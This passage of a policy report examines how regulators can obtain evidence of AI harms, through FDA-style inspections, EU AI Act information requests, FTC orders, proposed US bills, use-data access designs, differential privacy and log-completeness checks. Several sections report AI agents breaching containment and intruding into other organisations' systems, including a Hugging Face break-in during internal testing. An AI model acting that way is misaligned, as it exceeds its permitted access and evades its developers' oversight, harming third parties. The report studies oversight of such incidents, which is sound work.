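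An agency could test its system before relying on it. EMA tested the proportional reporting ratio by applying it to past reports on 191 medicines, whose official product information had gained 532 adverse reactions over about three and a half years. The study was designed to measure how much earlier the ratio could have prompted an investigation and how much extra work it would have created. An AI regulator could similarly check whether a rule applied to complaints from April 2025 would have flagged the ChatGPT update, and how many harmless updates the same rule would have flagged.

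Published use figures would probably help most, because they would let a regulator calculate rates instead of shares. Without them, researchers rely on weak substitutes. To estimate the spread of deepfake software, Abraham and colleagues counted how many people had bookmarked the main tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. California's mileage rule shows that a government can require use figures. The incident reports that AI developers must file in the EU, California and New York do not have to include such figures, so a regulator that spots a signal still has to ask the company how much its product was used.

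## Inspections and compulsory requests for information

A regulator can send inspectors to read a company's files, or order the company to produce records, to find out how much people used a product or whether the company left something out of its reports. Officials then no longer rely on the company's judgment about what was worth reporting, though they still depend on what it wrote down and kept.

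### How an FDA inspection finds an unreported event

Federal law lets an FDA investigator with a written notice of inspection enter a device maker's premises at reasonable times and copy its device records. Refusing her is an offence. If the maker of the scan-reading software had closed 400 complaints in two years without reporting them, an investigator could use this power to obtain the list.

The inspector picks a sample of the files. In each one she looks for the day an employee first heard of the event, the decision on whether to report it, and the written reason. She also searches the FDA's database for a matching report. One file might describe a tumour that the software missed and that grew for eight months, with a note that the radiologist should have caught it. Part 803 requires the company to report such an event even if user error contributed to it, so the missing report is a violation.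 Another file might match a report that the company filed 90 days after the first phone call, when the limit is 30.

If 20 of the 400 complaints should have been reported as adverse events, a random sample of 30 has about an 80 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only four should have been, the chance falls to 27 percent. Investigators can improve these odds by searching for terms such as "missed" or "delayed diagnosis" to find files that look serious, and by reading service records as well as complaints. Finding one case that wrongly went unreported may also reveal a faulty procedure that affected many others.

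At the end of the visit, the investigator lists the failures on Form 483. The company has 15 working days to reply if it wants the FDA to consider its answer before deciding what to do next. If the failures are serious and the answer is poor, the FDA can send a warning letter, which it publishes. A company that ignores the letter risks a court injunction, a fine or the seizure of its products.

iRhythm, a maker of heart monitors, received such a letter dated May 25, 2023. Its Zio AT is a patch that records a patient's heartbeat, with software that picks out irregular rhythms and sends them for review while the patient is still wearing it. The FDA had inspected the company's site in Cypress, California, the previous August. The letter alleged breaches of both the reporting rule and the quality-system rule. One of the agency's concerns was a cap on the number of recordings the patch would transmit,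 after which it kept recording but stopped sending.

Patients and doctors can't easily notice a warning that never arrives, so complaints alone would tend to miss this fault. Inspections can uncover what a company failed to report, but they are a slow way to warn anyone, as nine months passed between the inspection and the letter.

The American quality rule that took effect in February 2026 lets FDA investigators read internal audits, supplier audits and reports of management reviews during routine inspections. The old rule exempted these records, and the FDA could ask only for an executive's written assurance that the audits and reviews had taken place. If an internal auditor wrote in March 2026 that staff were closing complaints without a medical opinion, an investigator can read that audit and ask what the managers did about it.

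The exemption was meant to keep auditors candid, and some may now write more guardedly. The loss of candor is probably small, because the private auditors who certify companies under ISO 13485 already read these records, though they cannot issue warning letters.

### What European authorities can demand

The EU's AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities powers over high-risk systems and gives the AI Office powers over general-purpose models.

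| Article | Who can use it | What they can get | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | National authorities | Documents showing that the system complies, and automatic logs that the provider controls | A reasoned request |
| 74 | Market surveillance authorities | Full documentation, and the data used to train, validate and test the system, by remote access if appropriate | Only what the authority needs for its task |
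| 74 | Market surveillance authorities | Source code | The code is necessary to assess compliance, and checks based on the data and documents have failed or fallen short |
| 91 | The Commission, through the AI Office | Technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance | The request states its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | The Commission, through the AI Office | Access to the model for evaluation, including source code | The information already gathered is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |

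Suppose applicants in the Netherlands complain that a hiring tool rejects older people. The Dutch authority could ask the provider for its logs and compare rejection rates by age. The training data might explain any gap, for instance if the software learned from past decisions by employers who preferred younger staff. General EU product law also allows authorities to obtain samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 lets them do so remotely. An official could therefore sign up as an employer and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age.

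The restrictions on source code matter less than they seem to, because the behaviour of a system that learned from data comes from the weights and the data, while the code mostly describes how training and processing work. A regulator would probably learn more about age discrimination from the paired CVs than from the code.

The limit on logs is more serious because Article 21 covers only logs under the provider's control. If each employer runs the hiring software on its own computers, the provider may hold none, and the authority would have to approach the employers one by one. A company that gives national authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. Authorities will have few targets for these powers until the postponed high-risk rules start to apply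 in December 2027.

The AI Office, by contrast, has been able to compel answers since August 2026 instead of asking informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, the Commission may request information directly from a provider. It may also do so on behalf of the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, if the panel makes a well-supported case.

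If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do it. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91* describes this use of outside experts and mentions restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model as possible enforcement measures. The maximum fine given in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, also applies to a provider that refuses access or gives a misleading answer, so the fine for hiding a breach can be as high as the fine for the breach itself.

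The office wants to try cooperation before compulsion. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers voluntarily explain their practices, its "first tool of choice".

### The AI Office's first requests

On August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests were titled "Simple request for information", and those sent to providers of models with systemic risk included extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a founder of a firm that represents such providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

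Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would not name the recipients when she announced the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests. Others had not, because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

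The safety questions covered:

- how developers protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The last question is the closest the AI Office has publicly come to asking about use data. But it concerns a provider's method of monitoring, so the provider could answer it fully without disclosing any conversations or how many harmful ones it had found.

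By mid-October the office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' intrusions into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the office judged the documents insufficient. The scientific panel then added its own questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to identify the instances in which their models had breached containment, say whether any had affected the EU, and describe what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security.

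These questions are much better than the general ones in August. Asking for *all* breaches of containment covers incidents that a company considered too minor to report, including those outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI would have to decide whether to list its agents' activity at RubyGems, and it could be fined for a misleading omission.

Neither Virkkunen's August interview nor the Commission's November account of the panel gives a deadline for replies or an outcome. According to Euractiv, if a company does not respond, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine for silence only after that. A company could therefore gain some time by not responding, though this would draw attention to it.

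According to Constantin, some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The argument is strongest for a model that the developer has never released. It is weaker where a test involves a model already on sale, or where the same safeguards and staff protect both released and unreleased models. The AI Office can also reasonably ask how a provider manages the risks of its released models, and a recent escape is relevant evidence of how well it does so. If the companies cite the exemption and refuse to answer, the EU's courts may have to decide.

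### The FTC's orders to chatbot companies

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies to provide information about the risks that companion chatbots pose to children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they test and monitor for harm before and after release, enforce age limits, use what people tell the chatbots, and earn money from keeping users engaged.

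The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It does not have to wait for a complaint, which is useful with chatbots because families may not know about harmful conversations. It can also ask competitors the same questions and compare their answers, which a single incident report does not allow.

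The drawback is that these studies are slow. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. A chatbot company may replace its models several times in that period, so a study that took as long would describe products that no longer existed. The companies also write their own answers, and the FTC would have to issue further demands to check them against the underlying records.

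### California and New York

Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law provides for routine inspections like the FDA's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services reads the reports and summaries that developers send, but SB 53 gives it no right to enter developers' offices or query their logs. New York's new office can require large developers to register and file disclosure statements, which the companies also write themselves.

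The attorneys general are in a stronger position because each can issue subpoenas under general state law. California's attorney general could use one to obtain OpenAI's records in his investigation of the Hugging Face hack. However, a subpoena needs an investigation to justify it, and an investigation usually begins after somebody has noticed a problem.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues use the title phrase to describe SB 53's approach. Verification is so far the weaker part of that approach, and they acknowledge that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Without a right to inspect, the state can check a developer's report only against public information, whistleblowers' accounts and the developer's other statements.

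### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two proposals in Congress would go much further. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, are preparing the SAFE AI Act, which exists only as a discussion draft. They released an outline in November that promised safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

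*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares two AI bills with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
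| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government standards |
| Internal use | Not the focus of the comparison | Not the focus of the comparison | Tests before a company uses a model internally |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain human oversight of their research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

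Government evaluators inside a company have an advantage over officials who request information in writing. They can ask an engineer what a strange log entry means, and they may hear about a problem before the company has decided whether it meets the legal definition of a reportable event. US nuclear regulators already post resident inspectors at commercial power plants for similar reasons, and rotate them so they do not become too close to the staff.

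But Hashim and colleagues describe the evaluators' job as testing models before deployment, and the tests may not reveal how millions of people will use a model afterwards. The final bill would also need to give the evaluators access to monitoring records and complaints for them to provide early warning of harm. An evaluator posted inside OpenAI in May 2026 who could see only test results might have learned nothing about the irregular activity that the company had noticed.

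Schiff seemed to favour something similar before he introduced his bill. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" within AI companies and wanted the law to require them. The MONITOR Act would instead rely on verification organisations, whose independence will depend on who chooses them, who pays them and whether they must give the government everything they find.

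Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until mid-2028, after an 18-month delay. But the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The secretary would therefore have to decide whether to halt a model before the evaluators who could advise on it were in place.

### Too few people who can do the work

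A right to inspect is of little use without staff who know what to look for. An FDA investigator can learn to check dates and reasons in a complaint file, but interpreting the logs of several hundred agents requires knowledge that AI companies pay very well for. Few people have it. Of the contributors to the report by Singer and colleagues, for example, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

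The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes the same point about a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up. The institute also argues that, because there are only about five frontier companies to assess, the government could do the work faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors. That is a good argument for the SAFE AI Act's approach over the MONITOR Act's, provided the government can hire the staff it needs.

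The EU has tried to bring in outside expertise. Besides the scientific panel, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises an earlier workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. Qualifications and independence can conflict, since many of the people best qualified to examine frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

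### Asking for records without knowing what exists

Officials cannot ask for a specific record if they do not know it exists. California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise for the rest of its crash footage only after another agency mentioned that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Officials face the same problem with AI developers, whose internal systems differ and change often. A request for "incident reports" might miss an employee's message in a chat channel or an alert that nobody followed up.

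Broad questions help, but companies have to interpret them. When the AI Office asks for all breaches of containment, each company has to decide what counts as containment, and it cannot report breaches it has not detected. A better first request might ask for an inventory of which logs the company keeps and for how long, which alerts its monitoring produces, and how many of those alerts staff reviewed last month. Officials could then ask for specific records. The AI Office's August question about monitoring could serve as this first request if the office follows it up.

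An employee who can name the right log may save regulators months of correspondence. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched tools for complaints and for whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

### Deleted logs

Regulators usually request information long after an incident, when the records may already be gone. If a developer deletes logs after 30 days, the logs of an incident in May will be gone before outsiders reveal it in September. Even the six months of retention that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems would barely cover the time between such an incident and an official's request. A regulator can order a company to stop deleting records, but the order cannot recover those already deleted.

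Storing logs for longer would help investigators but reduce users' privacy. A narrower rule would require the company to keep the relevant logs as soon as its staff suspect a serious problem, even if they later decide not to report it. This would protect evidence in the cases that matter most, but not in incidents that staff overlook.

### Investigations that the company controls

Companies often prefer to invite outsiders to review them before a regulator compels them to answer. Such reviews can be quick and produce much technical detail, but the company sets the terms, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research. A regulator using Article 91 could have asked about the irregular activity in May, which fell outside the period the researchers examined.

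In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations called companies' recent transparency commitments a step forward, but said that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory, independent audits. The AI Office's experience supports their position, since it found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient.

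The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The deadline puts pressure on companies that have no auditor, but a developer can choose an auditor with modest demands and replace one that asks too much. The government could reduce this risk by approving the auditors, setting a minimum scope for their work and receiving their findings at the same time as the company.

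## Proposals for direct access to use data, and how it could work

An inspection or information request begins when an official has a question. Direct access would be routine and could begin before anyone has reported or suspected harm. Some proposals would give this access to regulators, and others only to researchers. The difference matters because researchers can publish what they find but, unlike regulators, cannot penalize the company for it.

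### Access for regulators

*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes three kinds of information about a released model: which companies build it into their products, how people use those products, and what harm results. Stein and Dunlop write that regulators would ideally receive the first kind, much as Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives anonymised payment data from card companies. They are warier about the second kind, because government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. They mention the option of monitoring only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

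Later that year, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argued in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should link use data to incident data. For example, complaints from rejected applicants might reveal a bias in a CV-screening tool. Use data might then show that half the large employers in a region rely on that tool, so the bias could shut people out of many of the jobs they apply for.

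Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could ask for first, including the amount of use by industry and region, what people use models for (such as therapy or medical questions), and how far applications let a model use other tools. These are all totals, so officials would not have to read any conversations. Companies could provide them voluntarily, but the government would then learn most about the companies that chose to cooperate. Stein and colleagues therefore also suggest compulsory surveys, which Britain's statistics office can impose on businesses under a 2017 law.

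*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed scheme, modelled on the disclosure of trades in financial markets. Companies with high-risk applications would provide three live feeds: event logs with mathematical privacy protection, traces of what the system did, and a record of each model's version, training and known limits. Academics could see limited samples of data, and accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements. Regulators would have "subpoena-level rights", but this is the least developed part of the scheme, and a subpoena is closer to a one-off demand for records than to routine access.

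Other proposals are briefer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) suggests that frontier developers report periodically on how people use their systems and with what effects, and give the authorities unredacted copies. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a proposal to identify agents, track them in real time and log what they do. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues for access to more technical records. If developers lose control of an AI system, the most important traces will probably be in cloud companies' logs, billing records and network data, which outsiders cannot see unless the law compels disclosure. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a recommendation from The Future Society, a think tank, on statutory access to incident data, which is narrower than use data.

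None of these proposals sets out a plan for sending every conversation to a government agency.

### Access for researchers

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, covers only researchers' access to use data from popular consumer chatbots. It argues that policymakers cannot set priorities without knowing which harms are common. For example, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections in 2024, after tests showed that chatbots often got such questions wrong. Without use data, nobody outside Google could tell whether this mainly prevented misinformation or stopped people from learning about candidates.

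Nicholas proposes three routes. Users could donate their own chats, companies could publish statistics about use in sensitive fields such as health and education, and companies could give researchers protected access to chat logs. He wants lawmakers to shield researchers who collect donated chats through browser extensions, and to let companies test access programmes without legal repercussions.

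Companies have commercial reasons to resist sharing use data, besides their users' privacy. Nicholas cites researchers at Berkeley who spent $300 to turn Meta's LLaMA model into a competing chatbot by training it on 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations. Giving logs to a regulator that keeps them secret is less likely to help competitors than giving them to a researcher who publishes them, but it carries more risk of a fine.

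### Five designs

The designs below run from the one that shows a regulator least to the one that shows it most.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals | The company's own questions and logs | Percentages in a public report |
| Totals on request | The regulator's definitions and the company's logs | Regular figures in a fixed format |
| Queries on the company's servers | The regulator's questions and a large sample of conversations | Counts, and descriptions of groups of conversations |
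| Samples in a secure room | A few thousand complete conversations | Readers' notes and counts, after a privacy check |
| A continuous copy of raw logs | Every prompt, output and agent's action | Whatever the agency chooses to calculate |

**Published totals** take little effort to produce, and several companies already publish them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) described an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 percent of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002 percent broke the company's election rules. Even if the whole sample was American, the second figure represents only about five conversations, so the true rate could be a third of that figure or more than double it.

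A company can also mislead without publishing anything false, because it chooses the questions. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that two AI companies' recent reports on use do not mention erotic content. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate" such reports. The reports are also difficult to compare. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all sorted conversations using the same catalogue of work tasks but reported the results at different levels of detail.

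**Totals on request** would make companies' figures comparable, because the regulator would set the definitions. It could ask every large chatbot company for its monthly users, the share of them under 18, and the number of conversations about self-harm, along with the date of any change to the classifier that counts them. These totals would supply the denominators missing from today's incident reports. Because the company would still do the counting and could interpret "about self-harm" narrowly, the regulator would need the power to recalculate a few of the figures and to fine a company for false ones. Reporting would take little extra work, since a company that has written a query once can rerun it every month. Stein and colleagues note that competitors could use figures by industry or region to find gaps in the market, which is a reason to keep those figures confidential.

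**Queries on the company's servers** have been tried publicly, but only with researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each team wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was seeking, and a Claude model answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations. The teams received categories and percentages but never saw a conversation. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not block a finding because it was unflattering.

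Anthropic still drew the samples, ran the queries and decided what to release. According to the *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company altered or removed categories that described how users had got around safeguards, which covered 3 to 4.3 percent of the conversations reviewed in each study. A safety regulator would particularly want to see those categories. A dishonest company could also leave the worst conversations out of the sample. The regulator could make this harder by having the company list all its conversations by number and then picking the sample from that list itself.

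The computing is cheap, at an estimated $48.81 for a run of 100,000 conversations, according to Anthropic in 2024. Staff time is the larger expense, and Anthropic found the pilot slow and demanding to run. The partnerships began in February and the first results appeared in August, which would be far too slow for a regulator checking a dangerous update.

**Samples in a secure room** let a reader see whole conversations on a computer from which nothing can be copied. The reader can tell that an apparent threat is a line from a novel, or that a chatbot's advice got worse over three hours. Nicholas discusses a digital version for researchers, called a data clean room.

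Officials would need a lot of time to find rare harms by reading randomly chosen conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, they would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. Officials would do better to read some conversations that the company's classifiers flagged and a random sample of those they did not. The flagged conversations would show how many alarms are false, and the unflagged ones would help estimate how much harm the classifiers miss. If 3,000 unflagged conversations contain no harm, the rate among all unflagged conversations is probably below one in 1,000. The company could cheat by editing or preselecting the sample, and a reader could leak what they saw.

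**A continuously updated copy of raw logs** would let an agency ask new questions about past conversations without alerting the company. If users complained about an update, analysts could check the same day whether the chatbot's replies had changed. The company could still withhold records, but it would have to decide which ones before it knew what the agency would look for.

Storage would be a small part of the cost. A billion messages a day at two kilobytes each come to two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The agency would need many analysts and very good security, because a single break-in could expose millions of people's medical, legal and sexual questions. The agency could also misuse the logs, for instance by passing them to the police or using them to find government critics. People who feared this might stop asking chatbots about abuse or illness. For consumer chatbots,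 these dangers seem to outweigh any advantage this design has over the other four. The case is stronger for agents that run industrial equipment, whose logs may contain little about anyone's private life.

### Why removing names is not enough

Deleting names, addresses and account numbers from chatbot conversations protects users poorly, because the other details they give can still identify them. Suppose a teacher on a small island asks a chatbot how to leave her husband, who runs the island's only fire station. Any neighbour could recognise her without a name. Deleting mentions of the island, her job and the fire station would hide her better, but an official could then no longer judge whether the chatbot's advice suited her situation.

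A second technique is to release information only about groups above a minimum size, but readers can sometimes work out the size of a hidden group by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, where the published results show low frustration in 70 percent and medium frustration in 29 percent. The system hides the "high" category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains one conversation.

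Minimum sizes also hide rare events, which is a drawback for a safety regulator. If five people in a sample describe the same dangerous malfunction and the minimum is 50, the malfunction won't appear in the results. A regulator could accept a lower minimum for results that only its own staff will see.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, whatever else they already know. The company adds random noise to the result, so that it would look almost the same with or without that person's data. Formally, a randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's records, and any set of possible results *S*,

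P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise.

Suppose 41 people in a town, including Maria, asked a chatbot about suicide last week. Without her, the count would be 40. When one person can change a count by at most one, the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 2, and the published count will be within six of the true count 95 percent of the time.

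Suppose the published count is 43. That result is about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as likely if Maria is in the data as if she is not. An employer who thought there was a 50 percent chance that she had asked about suicide could raise that estimate to 62 percent, but no published count could justify a higher one.

An error of six hardly matters in a national count of 100,000, but it makes a count of three useless. The protection also weakens with each answer. Ten such questions about the same people could have a combined ε of 5, and e^5 is about 148. To keep the same protection, a regulator with many questions must accept more noise in each answer. It should also count people instead of conversations. If Maria had 30 conversations about suicide, she could change a count of conversations by 30, and hiding her contribution would take 30 times as much noise.

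### Clio's machine-made summaries

Noisy counts answer questions that an official has already thought of. Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, partly to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. It was also the tool behind the 2026 pilot. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
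2. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups similar answers.
3. The system drops groups with too few conversations or users.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any that reveal private information.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the categories with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. Clio also helped Anthropic discover a network of automated accounts producing spam, a pattern that would be hard to see in any single conversation.

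These figures don't show that Clio can measure harm. Anthropic warns that it tested accuracy only on questions about topics, not on judgments about a model's behaviour or a user's feelings. The Stanford team in the pilot did ask for judgments, such as how much was at stake in a task. The team checked each question by labelling ten public conversations by hand, and *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports that the model's initial accuracy was 56 percent.

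Clio also tends to exaggerate problems. Its instructions favour summaries that name harmful behaviour clearly, so ordinary guidance on a legal question may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice". If asked what the chatbot did wrong, the model will find a fault in nearly every conversation. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories instead, with an option for "nothing notable". A regulator could use Clio to find a possible signal, but would need another method to calculate a rate. Reading a few hundred of the same conversations in a secure room would show how often the model's answers were wrong.

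Researchers also dispute how private the summaries are. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed on their own copy of Clio that an outsider could extract the medical history from up to 65 percent of artificial medical chats. Anthropic considers this kind of attack impractical against the real service. It also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London examine the pilot's data for two weeks, and they could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues respond that the audit did not rule out their attack and only a formal guarantee such as differential privacy would be enough. Tamkin and colleagues had found such guarantees hard to apply to written summaries, though at least one newer system, Urania, provides them. Until such systems are common, it would be safer for a regulator to keep detailed summaries to itself and publish only counts with random noise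 added.

### Checking that the data are complete

All five designs depend on the company's logs, so a regulator needs ways to find out whether anything is missing.

One way to check that a provider's logs are complete is to compare them with its bills. Providers count the *tokens*, or fragments of words, that a model reads and writes for each request, and charge many business customers by the token. If a company billed for ten trillion tokens in a month but its logs account for only nine trillion, it would have to explain the difference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates token accounting as deployable now, because the major providers already do it. Free chats produce no bill, so the regulator would have to compare the logs for those chats with the company's use of computing power.

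Officials could also use the chatbot under ordinary accounts and later look for their own conversations in the logs. If the company had left out 5 percent of conversations at random, officials who ran 60 test conversations would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But a company trying to hide harm would leave out the harmful conversations, so some of the tests would have to resemble those.

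Donated chats could serve the same purpose. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on 553 transcripts that users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI gave to researchers. Removing very short chats and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity left 145. The donors chose what to share, so the transcripts are a poor guide to what is typical. That matters less here, because one genuine conversation missing from the logs is enough to raise a question, though the user may have deleted it.

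To catch later tampering, the company could send the regulator a daily *hash*, a short code calculated from the whole log that changes if anyone alters a single character. The hash would not reveal anything the company left out before calculating it. Special hardware could eventually help by certifying which program processed a request. Ansari expects this to take two or three years, and the main obstacle is that providers have not built it into their services.

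These checks would catch carelessness and crude cheating. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI and found that the technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial use. However, they are ready only if whoever runs the model cooperates, and none would be adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

### What the logs leave out

Even complete logs cover only what passes through the provider's computers, so they miss openly available models that people run on their own machines. A regulator that watched only the large providers might therefore conclude that harmful use had fallen when it had moved elsewhere. Stein and colleagues point out that many people run openly available models on rented cloud servers, where the host could still supply some data.

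Business customers with no-retention agreements are another gap, and neither the original Clio study nor the 2026 pilot included business accounts. A mistake may do the most damage at a hospital or bank with such an agreement. These customers may still have records, because deployers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to keep logs. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes an exception where other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. To use the customers' logs, the regulator would have to collect data from thousands of deployers instead of a few providers.

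Information about one conversation may also be split between companies. If a small firm builds a therapy app on OpenAI's model, OpenAI processes the messages but may not know the user's age or what the app promised. The small firm knows both, but may not know that OpenAI has changed the model. To connect a harm with its cause, the regulator would need data from both companies and a way to match the records.

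A log also does not show what people did with an answer. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks for an email about an unpaid bill. The user may be a nervous freelancer or a fraudster, and the conversation could look the same either way.

Logs of customers' use would not have shown the break-in at Hugging Face, because it began in an internal test. To cover such events, a law on direct access would have to include records of training, testing and internal use. Few of the proposals specify whether they would include these records.

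## Where regulators already collect raw data, and the legal limits

In several other fields, officials already see or query raw records without waiting for a report of harm. Their experience shows what direct access costs, what it reveals and how it can fail. Direct access has also led to lawsuits. None of the cases below involves a regulator demanding chat logs, but the rulings suggest what legal challenges a law requiring AI providers to hand over those logs would have to withstand.

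| System | Records | Who holds them | What officials see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, United States | Insurance claims and health records | Insurers and health systems | Mostly totals, in answer to queries |
| Consolidated Audit Trail, United States | Orders for shares and options | One central database | Each order, without the customer's name |
| Electric vehicle platforms, China | Live readings from cars | Manufacturers and government platforms | The readings themselves |
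| Scooter programme, Los Angeles | The place and time of each ride | Scooter companies and the city | Each trip, without the rider's name |

### Sentinel sends questions to the data

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that would look for harm from medical products instead of waiting for reports. The system, called Sentinel, was supposed to cover 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012, according to slides from the Sentinel Coordinating Center (2016). It now gathers new data on about 138.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*.

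Insurers and health systems convert their billing and medical records into a common format but keep them on their own computers. Sentinel's operations centre sends each of them the same program to query those records. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, they run it and return the results, usually as totals. Suppose the FDA wants to compare a new blood thinner with an old one. One insurer might report that 40 of its 20,000 patients on the new drug went to hospital with bleeding, and 45 of its 30,000 on the old one. The centre combines these figures with everyone else's.

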